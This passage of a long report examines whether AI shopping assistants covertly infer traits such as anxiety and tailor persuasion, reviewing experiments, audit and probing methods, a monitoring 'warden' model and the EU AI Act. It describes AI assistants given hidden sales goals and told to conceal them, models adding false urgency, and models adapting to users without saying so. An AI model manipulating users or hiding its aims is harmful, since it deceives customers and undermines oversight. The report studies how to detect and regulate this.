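Personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. The plausible range is 0.22 to 0.64, so the gain is real but small. No method of personalisation added more than one point in any of the studies. Other changes to the models achieved more:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
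| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.50 |

In an earlier version of the paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversation styles with more checkable claims persuaded people more, by about 0.30 points per claim. Giving the model all those personal details increased persuasion about as much as one and a half extra claims, which didn't have to be true. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Moral reframing, which presents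 an argument in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

These figures measure the value of giving the model personal data in advance. They don't isolate the value of adapting during the conversation, because models without that data could still read every reply, including its function words, and adjust. Some of the 8.5 points might therefore come from adaptation that nobody recorded. The personal data were opinions and demographics, so the study doesn't directly test matching to personality.

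Tailoring might also need time to work. Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, had 90 people rate AI messages encouraging them to exercise, some of which were tailored to their Big Five questionnaire scores. Individually, the tailored messages were rated no better than the others. But people who had seen a larger share of tailored messages rated the messages overall as more personal and appropriate, and reported fewer negative feelings.

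Hofer and colleagues suggest that rapport builds up over repeated exchanges. But they didn't randomly assign the share each person saw. The shares differed because the models sometimes classified a situation as not needing a message, so people's situations might explain both the shares and the ratings. Participants rated messages they might have received in the past week, and the researchers didn't track what they did afterwards.

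### Covert and open persuasion

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers gave people an advert to read or a debate to join. The assistant in the coat example instead slips persuasion into a conversation about something else. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested that situation with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

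Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The abstract does not mention matching messages to personality. If tailoring increased the covert effect by 5%, the gain Hackenburg and colleagues found from using personal data, the effect would rise from 1 percentage point to 1.05.

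The covert chatbot could argue only when users happened to raise the policy, while the open conversation was entirely about it. The two groups therefore differed in how much argument they heard as well as in whether they knew about the persuasive aim. This comparison does not show that hiding the aim makes persuasion weaker.

Experiments that change only what people know about the chatbot give mixed results. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants first saw a card with the chatbot's persuasive purpose and its exact instructions. This reduced persuasion by an estimated two points or more on each of the 60 British policy issues tested. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which used AI conversations to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them had no detectable effect. Secrecy may therefore help a persuader in some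 conversations, but the covert chatbot's main difficulty was probably getting people to talk to it at all.

A shop has less of this difficulty than a political campaign. Customers who ask about coats have raised the subject themselves, and the assistant needs to influence them only until they pay, unless the shop takes returns. Political persuasion has to last longer, but much of it fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's effect on people's views was 12.9 points right after the conversation and 1.9 points when the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026.

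### What the pooled studies say

Meta-analysis results depend on how broadly one defines personalisation. *How persuasive is personalized advertising* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) pooled 53 experiments on personalised advertising in general. It found personalised adverts slightly more effective, with no sign of publication bias across 114 effect sizes, according to Randhawa's *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*.

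In *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026) examined attempts to infer personality from digital traces with machine learning and then tailor messages to the result. Across 41 studies, the traces accounted for only about 5% of the variance in personality (a correlation of about .22). Personality-tailored messages had negligible effects on behaviour. Once they controlled for flaws in the studies' design and evaluation, the combined effect of inference and tailoring approached zero.

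They also found that the rigour of a study's methods affected its reported accuracy more than the type of model or data did. Studies with weak methods tended to overstate how accurately traits could be inferred.

The two meta-analyses can both be right, because an advert can be personalised without any theory about the person's character. It's easy to see why an advert for winter coats would sell to someone who has been searching for them. "Approaches zero" describes an average, so some kinds of tailoring could still work, but anyone who claims a large effect has the burden of proof.

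### What imperfect inference costs

Even if matching works, a profiler that guesses traits will send some people the wrong message. Suppose the shop has two versions of its coat message, one for customers above the median in anxiety and one for those below it. The right version brings in g more than a generic message would, and the wrong version brings in g less. If the assistant guesses correctly for a share p of customers, the average gain per customer is

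p × g − (1 − p) × g = (2p − 1) × g

With perfect inference the gain would be g, so the share of the benefit that the shop keeps is 2p − 1. For a signal that correlates at r with the trait, p is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, the formula behind the earlier figures for people on the correct side of the median. Putting this into 2p − 1 gives

benefit kept = 2 × arcsin(r)/π

At r = .22, the assistant sends the right message to 571 of 1,000 customers and the wrong one to the other 429. The mistakes cancel out the benefit from 429 of the right messages, leaving the benefit from 142 customers, or 14% of what perfect inference would bring.

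| Source of the inference | r | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nine function-word categories together | .11 | 7% |
| Chats with a plain assistant | .117 | 7% |
| Digital traces, from Perla and colleagues | .22 | 14% |
| Facebook posts read by a language model | .29 | 19% |
| Chats designed to draw out personality | .44 | 29% |

The questionnaire-based advert for the weekend in Rome raised the amount people said they would spend by $58. With this adjustment, the increase would be about $8 at r = .22 and $17 at r = .44. The adjustment doesn't apply to the Facebook adverts, because those results already include the errors from guessing a trait from one Like.

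The calculation assumes that the trait and the signal jointly follow a bell curve, that half of the customers get each message, and that everyone gains or loses the same amount. The last assumption probably understates the benefit of profiling. The assistant makes most of its mistakes on people near the median, and the wrong message should do them little harm, because someone just above the median in anxiety is hardly different from someone just below it. If the gain or loss grows in proportion to a person's distance from the median, the share of the benefit kept equals r, so the two figures rise from 14% to 22% and from 29% to 44%.

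A more important assumption is that a mismatched message reduces persuasion as much as a matched one increases it. Caffier and colleagues tested this directly in their donation experiments, which included matched, generic and mismatched messages. Participants saw six short social media posts asking for money for cancer charities and could split a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. People and GPT-4.5 wrote versions for 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religion, which participants reported themselves. In the mismatched condition, a religious, right-leaning older man might see a post meant for a non-religious, left-leaning young woman.

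In the first experiment (658 people), matched posts raised no more money than generic ones, while mismatched posts raised less. In the second (642 people), the money followed the reverse pattern, with a gain from matching and almost no loss from mismatching. But people's ratings of how persuasive the AI's posts were still showed a loss and no gain:

| Second experiment | Matched | Generic | Mismatched |
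|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given to each post | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness of AI-written posts, out of 7 | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |

If a profiler is right 57% of the time, the donation figures imply that tailoring would raise 1.4 percentage points more of the bonus per post than generic appeals, which is 55% of the full benefit. The ratings imply that it would lower persuasiveness by 0.17 points, so the charity would do better to send everyone the generic post. At this accuracy (r = .22), tailoring beats generic appeals only if a wrong message loses less than 1.33 times what a right one gains (571 / 429).

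The experiments probably exaggerate the effect of a typical mistake, since the mismatched posts usually got all four characteristics wrong. A shop that misjudges only how anxious someone is makes a smaller error, which the customer may not notice. The shop could also tailor messages only when it is fairly sure of the customer's trait. At r = .22, a customer whose signal is two standard deviations above the mean has a 67% chance of being above the median in the trait. But only about one customer in 44 has a signal that strong, and the rest would get the generic message.

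### Small averages, large numbers and a few people

A small effect can still be valuable to a company. In the puzzle game campaign, the tailored advert produced about 50 more installs per 100,000 people than the company's usual one, and each install cost $2.91 instead of $3.21. When a language model writes the adverts, tailoring them costs almost nothing, so even a much smaller gain could be worth having, provided that wrong guesses about people's traits don't cancel it out.

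If a million people each move 0.43 points on a 100-point opinion scale, most may have become slightly more or less sure of what they already thought. The number of votes or purchases this changes depends on how many people were close to a decision, so the shift doesn't imply that 4,300 people, or 0.43% of them, changed sides.

An average can also hide a minority who react strongly. A gain of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved by 0.43, or that 2% of people moved by 21.5 and the rest did not move. The second case would be far more worrying if the 2% were people in distress. Training on user approval produced this kind of pattern in simulations by Williams and colleagues.

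Most experiments couldn't detect such a group in real people. A study with 1,000 participants would include about 20 of them, and the heart-rate experiment by Wei and colleagues, with 24 participants, would probably include none. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants, but finding a susceptible group also requires knowing what its members have in common, and the researchers didn't set out to measure distress. So far there is no good evidence for or against the idea that a strongly susceptible minority explains the small average effects.

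Nobody seems to have tested the whole chain in the coat example, from function words to an inferred trait, a tailored message and a sale. One likely reason is that the effect would be too small to detect without a very large experiment. Suppose 10% of customers buy after a generic message, and perfect tailoring would raise this to 11%. An experiment would need about 15,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the assistant inferred the trait from function-word rates alone, at r = .11, it would keep 7% of the benefit and raise sales from 10% to 10.07%. Detecting that increase would take about 2.9 million customers in each group. A large online platform already has that many customers, but a university couldn't recruit them.

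## How covert profiling can be detected

A customer who reads "only two left" can't tell whether the assistant writes that to everyone. To find out, someone has to compare the reply with other replies, look at the model's internal calculations or check the company's records. Each approach needs a different kind of access.

| Method | Access needed | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Paired messages | The ability to chat with the assistant | Whether replies change with the wording |
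| Probes | The model's internal calculations | Whether they contain information about a trait |
| Altering the calculations | The same, plus the ability to change them | Whether replies depend on that information |
| Records | Exported data, instructions or logs | What the company stored or asked for |
| A second model as a monitor | The user's conversation | Whether a reply uses a manipulative tactic |

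### The same request in different words

An outsider can test a shop's assistant without the shop's help by sending it a personal version of a request, full of "I" and "my", and an impersonal one, and comparing the replies. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, in a similar way to find out whether it serves speakers of different English dialects equally well. They typed 720 prompts into the app by hand, based on questions that Amazon had published, using a new account and clearing the chat history after each prompt.

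An outside audit can show that wording changes a model's reply, but it can't show why. One test of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, compared questions with and without the function word "is". When a question about a product contained "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly 6 times out of 108. When the question left out "is", as speakers of African American English and Singaporean English often do, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering 25 times out of 36. Nothing suggests that Rufus had profiled anyone, and it seems to have treated the question as a search.

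Suppose the coat shop's assistant adds an urgent appeal to 20% of its replies to the impersonal version and 30% of its replies to the personal one. The number of replies an auditor needs for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an assistant that treats both versions alike would trigger a false alarm in one audit out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the audit would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. Filling in the rates gives

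n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

If the auditor then found urgent appeals in 58 of 290 replies to the impersonal version (20%) and 87 of 290 replies to the personal one (30%), the estimated difference would be 10 percentage points, with a plausible range of 3 to 17. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about five of 1,000 such audits.

A customer who tries each version of the message once learns almost nothing, because the replies can differ by chance. If the assistant adds urgent appeals to 20% of its replies to each version, there is still a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) that only the personal message will get one.

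The formula also assumes that replies are independent. When Harvey and colleagues repeated a prompt, Rufus gave the same answer each time, so the repeats added no evidence. An auditor of such an assistant would need 290 different requests. If an assistant's replies vary, repeats help, but less than new requests do. For example, if the auditor collects ten replies to each message, and replies to the same message correlate at .05, the audit needs 1 + 9 × .05 = 1.45 times as many replies, or about 420 per version.

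People who code the replies shouldn't know which version each reply answers. The auditor may have to remove phrases that reveal it, such as "I understand that you're worried". The coders also need a rule for what counts as an urgent appeal. A useful model is the scoring instructions in *SCI-Defense* (2026), which deals with product descriptions written to manipulate AI-generated rankings. Under those instructions, manufactured pressure such as "last chance" scores high and plain statements of fact score low. A coder can't tell from the reply whether only two coats are really left, so the auditor should ask about the same coat in both versions at about the same time.

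### Keeping the meaning constant

Two messages that seem to differ only in style often differ in other ways. Harvey and colleagues examined pairs of tweets in which paid workers had "translated" African American English into standard American English. In over 10% of the pairs, the original contained more swear words than the translation. A model that reacts badly to swearing would therefore seem to be reacting to the dialect.

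With function words, the main risk is confusing "I" with the doubt in phrases such as "I'm not sure". An auditor can separate the two by varying them independently:

| | First person | No first person |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | "I'm not sure my coat will come by Friday." | "It's not certain that the coat will come by Friday." |
| Not doubtful | "I need my coat to come by Friday." | "The coat has to come by Friday." |

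If both first-person messages get more urgent appeals than the messages beside them, the pronouns probably matter. If the doubtful messages get more in both columns, the assistant is responding to doubt. Even a clear effect of the pronouns wouldn't prove that the assistant had inferred anxiety, because it might, for example, have taken "my coat" as a sign that the customer was shopping for themselves and not for a company.

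*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) shows how much checking a careful audit needs. Two language models rewrote American consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, each associated with a combination of age, education, social position and place. Three AI systems then decided whether each complaint deserved no action, a non-monetary remedy or money. In the main test of 1,000 complaints, styles associated with older, college-educated and higher-status people got slightly more generous decisions, but the gaps in how often a system awarded money never exceeded half a percentage point.

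Individual decisions varied more. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Most of this variation doesn't appear to be profiling. One of the systems, Jev, gives a probability for each remedy, which allowed Priest to measure how much probability moved from one remedy to another:

| Comparison | Average shift in probability |
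|---|---|
| The same text, scored twice | 2.1% |
| Two paraphrases in the same social style | 9.1% |
| Two paraphrases in different social styles | 9.2% |

Changing the social style made almost no difference beyond the effect of rewording the complaint. An auditor would therefore need to test several phrasings of both the personal and the impersonal message, because comparing only one of each could lead them to mistake an effect of wording for profiling.

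Priest also checked whether the rewrites had kept the facts by having two other language models compare a sample of them with the originals. One model flagged 3.3% of the rewrites for a change that could affect the decision, and the other flagged 11.7%. They agreed on 84.5% of the rewrites, but most of that agreement would have occurred by chance, because both left most rewrites unflagged. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only .16, where 1 is perfect. Decisions still varied among rewrites that neither model had flagged, so altered facts don't explain most of the instability.

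A last check is to change something that ought to affect the output. Priest had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each of 200 complaints in two ways. One version added a documented bank error and a financial loss, and the other presented the problem as the writer's own mistake or as something they had agreed to. In every system, the gap in decisions between these versions was at least 49 times as large as the largest gap between social styles. The small gaps between styles therefore can't be explained by the systems ignoring the text. For the coat shop, an auditor could ask directly whether the coat is about to sell out. If that didn't increase the number of stock warnings, something would be wrong with the test.

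### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the auditor finds 58 urgent appeals in one set of 290 replies and 61 in the other. The second rate is one percentage point higher, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5.5 points lower to 7.6 points higher. If the true rates were 20% and 23%, an audit of this size would detect the difference only about one time in seven. Detecting it four times in five would take about 2,900 replies per version. Yet over a million chats with customers who write in the personal style, those three points would mean 30,000 extra urgent appeals.

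Auditors can't use a new account with an empty history to learn what an assistant does with a profile built up over a year. To test this, they could run many accounts for months, using a personal writing style in half and an impersonal one in the rest, and then send the same neutral question from all of them. Adding more accounts would then improve the test more than collecting more replies from each one.

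The assistant's instructions may matter too. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) pairs messages in which a customer discloses a vulnerability with ones in which the customer doesn't. One customer writes, "I feel very anxious about this and cannot think straight", and the other writes, "I feel calm about this and can take my time." The assistant is given no sales goal, a sales goal, or a sales goal and an instruction to hide it. Comparing the results can separate unprompted adaptation from pressure the operator asked for. But these pairs test how an assistant responds to what customers say about themselves, so an assistant could treat both customers alike and still respond to function words.

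Someone who can't send thousands of messages to the real assistant can build a copy and test that instead. Harvey and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini instructions that a website claimed were those of Amazon's assistant, Rufus, then sent the copy 1,620 prompts automatically. Given the same prompts, the copy matched Rufus more than 90% of the time in whether it expressed uncertainty or asked for clarification. But the copy had no access to Amazon's product data, so the team couldn't check whether its answers were correct. A copy of the coat shop's assistant would also lack any profiles the shop had stored.

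Finally, an audit covers only the system running at the time, and the shop can change the model or its instructions the next day.

### Reading a trait from inside the model

Researchers who can see a model's internal calculations can look for evidence of profiling there as well as in its replies. They can train a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a user's psychological trait from the numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation.

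Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, did this with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available chatbot model. At each layer, the model represents each piece of text as 5,120 numbers, x₁ to x₅₁₂₀. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total s into a probability:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀

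probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training adjusts the weights until the probability is high for, say, conversations with older adults and low for all others. (The full formula can also include a constant.)

To get labelled examples, the researchers had language models invent 13,900 conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added an unfinished sentence to each one, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probe on the numbers at the end of that sentence. The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate on invented conversations held out of training.

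The added sentence prompts the model to guess, so this result alone doesn't show that the model tracks users' ages in ordinary conversation. But probes the team trained on the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence, were 91% to 96% accurate, so the information was already there.

Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that displays the four estimates beside the chat and lets users correct them. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were on average 78% accurate. Over all turns, they were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man who had not mentioned his gender got suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as female.

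The participants were few and highly educated, but the drop from over 90% to 78% fits later research. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared probes trained on artificial cues, such as direct statements about the user, with probes trained on natural conversations. In three models, the probes trained on artificial cues had F1 scores of .98 or .99 on similar examples but only .39 to .43 on natural conversations, compared with .70 to .72 for the probes trained on natural conversations. A probe trained on customers who write "I'm anxious" could therefore miss customers whose only sign of anxiety is how they use "I" and "but".

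These scores measure how well the probes predicted the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user, whether or not those answers were correct. That suits an audit, because a shop's AI assistant could mistreat a customer because of a wrong guess. The 13 characteristics Holmov and colleagues examined include emotional state, with options such as "stressed" and "sad", but none of the Big Five traits.

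### Why a readable trait may go unused

A model's calculations contain far more information than any single reply needs. Suppose two of the numbers a model computes are both higher when a customer is anxious. The rest of the model ignores the first number and adds a standard warning to the reply whenever the second is above 1. A probe could identify anxious customers very well from the first number alone, but raising or lowering that number would never change a reply.

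*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that probes of language models often rely on patterns that predict a concept but have little effect on what the model writes. Restricting the probes to the parts of the model's calculations that most affect later calculations made the probes much better at changing the model's output, and they still detected the concept nearly as well.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a trait by altering the model's representation of that trait and checking whether the reply changes. Chen and colleagues added a fixed pattern of numbers to several layers while the model answered questions such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, for example one with the model's representation of the user pushed towards "male" and one towards "female". GPT-4 then matched the answers to the users correctly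 for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the characteristic, compared with about 50% for guessing. In one case, the model first listed both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but replied that there were no direct flights after the researchers set its representation of the user's socioeconomic status to low.

This shows that the model's replies can depend on the representation, but not how often they do in ordinary use, because an artificial change to the representation may be larger than any that occurs in a real conversation. The change may also affect more than researchers intend. For example, making a customer seem anxious to the model might also make them seem poor. When Holmov and colleagues altered one characteristic in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's answer about that characteristic changed 78% of the time, but its answers about other characteristics also changed 37% of the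 time.

A more specific test for the coat shop would combine this method with the paired messages. Researchers would give the assistant the personal message but replace its internal estimate of anxiety with the estimate from the impersonal message. If the extra urgent appeals disappeared, the estimate probably caused them. If they continued, the wording might be influencing the assistant in another way, or the probe might have found the wrong pattern.

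Asking the model what it has inferred is much easier but less reliable. In Priest's audit, GPT-4o-mini labelled 96% of the rewritten complaints as coming from young people and 92% as coming from people with a college education, although half the styles were meant to sound old and half were meant to sound less educated. Its decisions still varied with education and social status.

Only people who can run the model themselves can use these methods. For a commercial assistant, that usually means the company that supplies the model.

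### Exports, instructions and logs

Records can show what a company stored and what it told the assistant to do. People with a legal right to their data can request a copy. Dash and colleagues were able to trace each ChatGPT memory in such exports to the message that triggered it. If a shop's export contained the note "customer is anxious" next to a message that only asked about sleeves, that would be strong evidence of covert profiling.

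A data export can't include a trait that the model inferred for one reply and never stored. It may also leave out information the company stored. Zaman and Hoque suspect this happens with ChatGPT's memories.

The operator's instructions to the assistant would show whether the shop had asked for tailored messages. Asking the assistant for these instructions is unreliable, because it may have been told to keep its goal secret. One of the prompts in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* tells the assistant to write as "a neutral, balanced advisor would". In October 2024, Harvey and colleagues did get what looked like the instructions for Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, by asking for them. Verifying such a text usually requires access to the operator's files, which an inspector might have. Even if the instructions are harmless, the assistant may still adapt its messages to customers without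 being told to.

Internal logs can contain much more than the chat. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) compares an AI companion's descriptions of itself with its internal records. The system generated and evaluated 57,038 candidate thoughts but started a message to the user with only 441 of them. A shop chatbot's logs might likewise contain remarks about customers that never appear in a reply. Logs without such remarks would prove little, however, because research by Zhong and colleagues, cited by Holmov and colleagues, found that advanced models changed their behaviour according to who the user seemed to be but rarely mentioned this.

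An operator with complete logs could check whether customers who use "I" more often get more urgent appeals. The topic might explain this pattern, since people with a late order probably write "I" more and also have a real deadline. To rule this out, the operator could replay real conversations with altered wording. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes an automated audit that removes cues about the user, sends the altered conversation to a fresh copy of the model and compares the two replies. Its instructions include pronouns among the cues to remove but suggest "my friend" as a neutral replacement for a name, which adds a first-person pronoun. The audit is designed to detect bias and flattery, so an operator would have to adapt it to test the effect of function words.

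### A second model that watches the conversation

Audits are too slow to help a customer in the middle of a chat. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second language model that reads the conversation and sends the user a private note when it detects manipulation. The warden has access only to the messages between the user and the assistant, and it can't block or change them.

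In the study, 120 participants each made four decisions with an AI's help. They chose a job candidate, an investment fund and a business strategy, and decided how much access to their files to give a coding assistant. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. Participants made the decision that served this goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was between 38 and 45 percentage points in three of the tasks, but only 19 points in the hiring task, where it could have been due to chance.

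The warden model was older and weaker than the model it monitored, so this protection doesn't require the most advanced system. In simulations where language models also played the users, explaining the suspected manipulation worked much better than giving a warning without an explanation.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. This figure is imprecise because the study included only about 240 honest conversations. In the hiring task, for example, the warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. Some false alarms did no harm, because people who refused access to a folder often offered to share just the file the assistant needed.

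The value of a warden depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose that 100 of a shop's 10,000 chats are manipulative. At the study's rates, a warden would prevent 35 bad decisions (35% of 100) and spoil about 850 good ones (8.6% of 9,900). If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the warden does more good than harm only when at least one chat in five is manipulative, because

8.6 / (35 + 8.6) = 20%

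In practice, falling for a scam may be far worse than passing up a good coat, which would justify a warden at a lower rate. Reducing the warden's false alarms would also help.

The warden detects persuasive tactics, not profiling. It can warn a customer about false urgency, but it can't detect whether calmer customers got the same message. It would probably also miss an assistant that truthfully mentions low stock only to anxious customers, because each conversation looks innocent alone. In some of the study's conversations, the AI received the user's Big Five scores from a questionnaire, but this didn't significantly increase its success. The study may have been too small to detect an effect.

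A warden also receives everything the user writes, including function words such as "I" and "but", so it could itself profile the user. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest running it on the user's device to protect privacy.

### Rewording messages before sending them

Users can try to reveal less. Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield, which predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message, warns the user if that information is sensitive and suggests a more general wording. For example, it would suggest replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

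The researchers tested two versions of the rewording tool on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that 94% of the rewordings from one version and all of those from the other revealed less about the user than the originals. ChatGPT's answers remained about as useful in roughly nine cases out of ten. The test compared only how closely each message linked the user to personal actions. It did not measure whether a model could still infer the user's traits.

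The cannabis example loses its "I" and the urgency of "really need" only because the tool turned a personal statement into a general question. The tool is designed to hide that the facts concern the user, not to disguise the user's style. The question is also still about quitting cannabis, so a model may reasonably infer that the person asking uses it.

Ordinary anonymisation does even less to hide style. Zaman and Garimella found that 34.5% of 1.24 million ChatGPT messages contained personal information, and half of the users disclosed some within the first 14% of their history. They removed the messages in which people described themselves, left the rest unchanged, including all the function words, and tested what a model could still infer. Both subject matter and style can therefore survive this kind of anonymisation.

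Rewriting the whole text removes more of the social style. Priest took 500 complaints, each written in all 36 social styles, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every version in one plain, polite style while keeping the facts. The table shows how much of the variation in each feature among versions of the same complaint was accounted for by the original social style, before and after rewriting.

| Feature | Before | After |
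|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 55% | 4% |
| Formality | 70% | 12% |
| Vocabulary | 72% | 32% |

The rewriting removed most differences in grammar and formality but left many in vocabulary. Priest didn't measure function words separately. In earlier research, the link between "I" and neuroticism usually survived when AI models rephrased essays, so someone who wants to hide that cue should check that the pronouns are gone. Replacing "I was wondering if you have my size in the grey coat" with "Is the grey coat available in size 12?" removes them without AI.

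Rewriting complaints in a standard style doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. It reduced GPT-4o-mini's gaps between education levels and between social positions by about 90%, although the estimates of the remaining gaps were too imprecise to rule out a difference. Jev had slightly favoured complaints written in an older or college-educated style, but after the rewriting it slightly favoured those originally written in a younger or less educated style.

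## What laws and company rules forbid

The coat shop hasn't necessarily broken a law if an audit finds that its assistant sends more urgent appeals to customers who sound anxious. No major law on AI or privacy mentions function words. Some rules restrict estimating a person's traits, some restrict using the estimate, and others apply only when a message does harm, so the assistant can comply with one kind and breach another.

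### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans a short list of practices, and the first bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
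2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

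The shop meets the first condition by running the assistant. The message "only two left" isn't subliminal, because the customer can read it, but it is deceptive if twenty coats remain. If the message is true, the shop meets the second condition only if the technique counts as purposefully manipulative. The European Commission applies this term to techniques that undermine free choice, typically by exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. One of its examples is a system that uses an individual's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages, which is close to what the assistant does.

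An assistant's unprompted adaptation can break the law even if nobody at the shop planned it. The European Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, as the chatbots in the simulations by Williams and colleagues did. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also interprets the ban as applying without any intent to manipulate. But the Commission doesn't count manipulation as purposeful if it is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. A shop that had tested its assistant for such behaviour could use this defence more easily than one that hadn't.

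The third condition requires a substantial effect on the decision. Regulators only have to show that the technique was likely to impair the decision of an average member of the targeted group, not that a customer changed their mind. For highly personalised manipulation, they may instead consider the likely effect on a particular individual, which would strengthen the case of a customer whose anxiety made the message unusually effective. In its defence, the shop could cite the small average effects found in most experiments on tailoring.

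Openness also matters. Under the guidelines, a system that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge to support them is using lawful persuasion, while one that secretly infers emotions and offers higher prices when a person is most likely to buy is using manipulation. An assistant that secretly picks out anxious customers to pressure resembles the second system, even if the price stays the same.

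### A coat is probably not a significant harm

A case against the shop would probably fail on the fourth condition. The European Commission suggests judging harm by its severity, scale, intensity, duration and reversibility, by how vulnerable the affected people are, and by whether it adds to other harms. Its examples of serious financial harm include fraudulent products and needless insurance that costs older people their savings. An unnecessary €150 coat is much less serious, and EU shoppers can usually return an online purchase within 14 days.

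A regulator can't simply add up small losses either. If a million customers each spent an extra €20, they would lose €20 million in total. The Commission considers the number of people affected, but it also expects the effect on each person to be significant. The same assistant would face greater legal risk if it sold high-interest loans, or if it pressured one distressed customer every day for a year.

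A company that breaches Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a retailer with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €70 million. The Commission argues that because the penalties are so high, regulators should interpret the bans narrowly.

### Low mood and the listed vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. It doesn't require proof that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the law assumes that people in these groups are less able to protect themselves.

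The list does not include low mood, and the European Commission explicitly excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it. The table applies the guidelines to customers the assistant might single out.

| Customer's situation | Does Article 5(1)(b) protect it? |
|---|---|
| High neuroticism | No, personality isn't listed |
| A bad week or loneliness | No |
| Depression lasting years | Possibly, as a disability |
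| Temporary unemployment or heavy debt | Possibly, as an economic situation |
| Old age with reduced cognitive capacity | Yes, as a vulnerability due to age |

Depression could qualify as a disability because the Act's definition includes long-term mental impairments that, together with other barriers, hinder someone's full participation in society. An episode of a few weeks probably wouldn't qualify. A system that exploits a weakness the Act doesn't list can still fall under Article 5(1)(a) if it does so by manipulative means.

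Even when a customer has a listed vulnerability, the ban applies only if the assistant exploits it. Under the guidelines, targeting people in low-income postcodes with predatory loans can count as exploiting poverty, because the postcode is a close proxy for being poor. Targeting people by the model of their phone doesn't count, because the link is too loose. If the courts applied the same reasoning to disability, targeting customers by their use of "I" would be more like targeting them by phone model, because only about 13 of every 100 customers flagged this way would be depressed, compared with 10 by chance. The shop would then avoid the ban because its signal was poor, although those 13 customers would get the same pressure as if the signal had been good.

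### Emotion recognition, but only from the body

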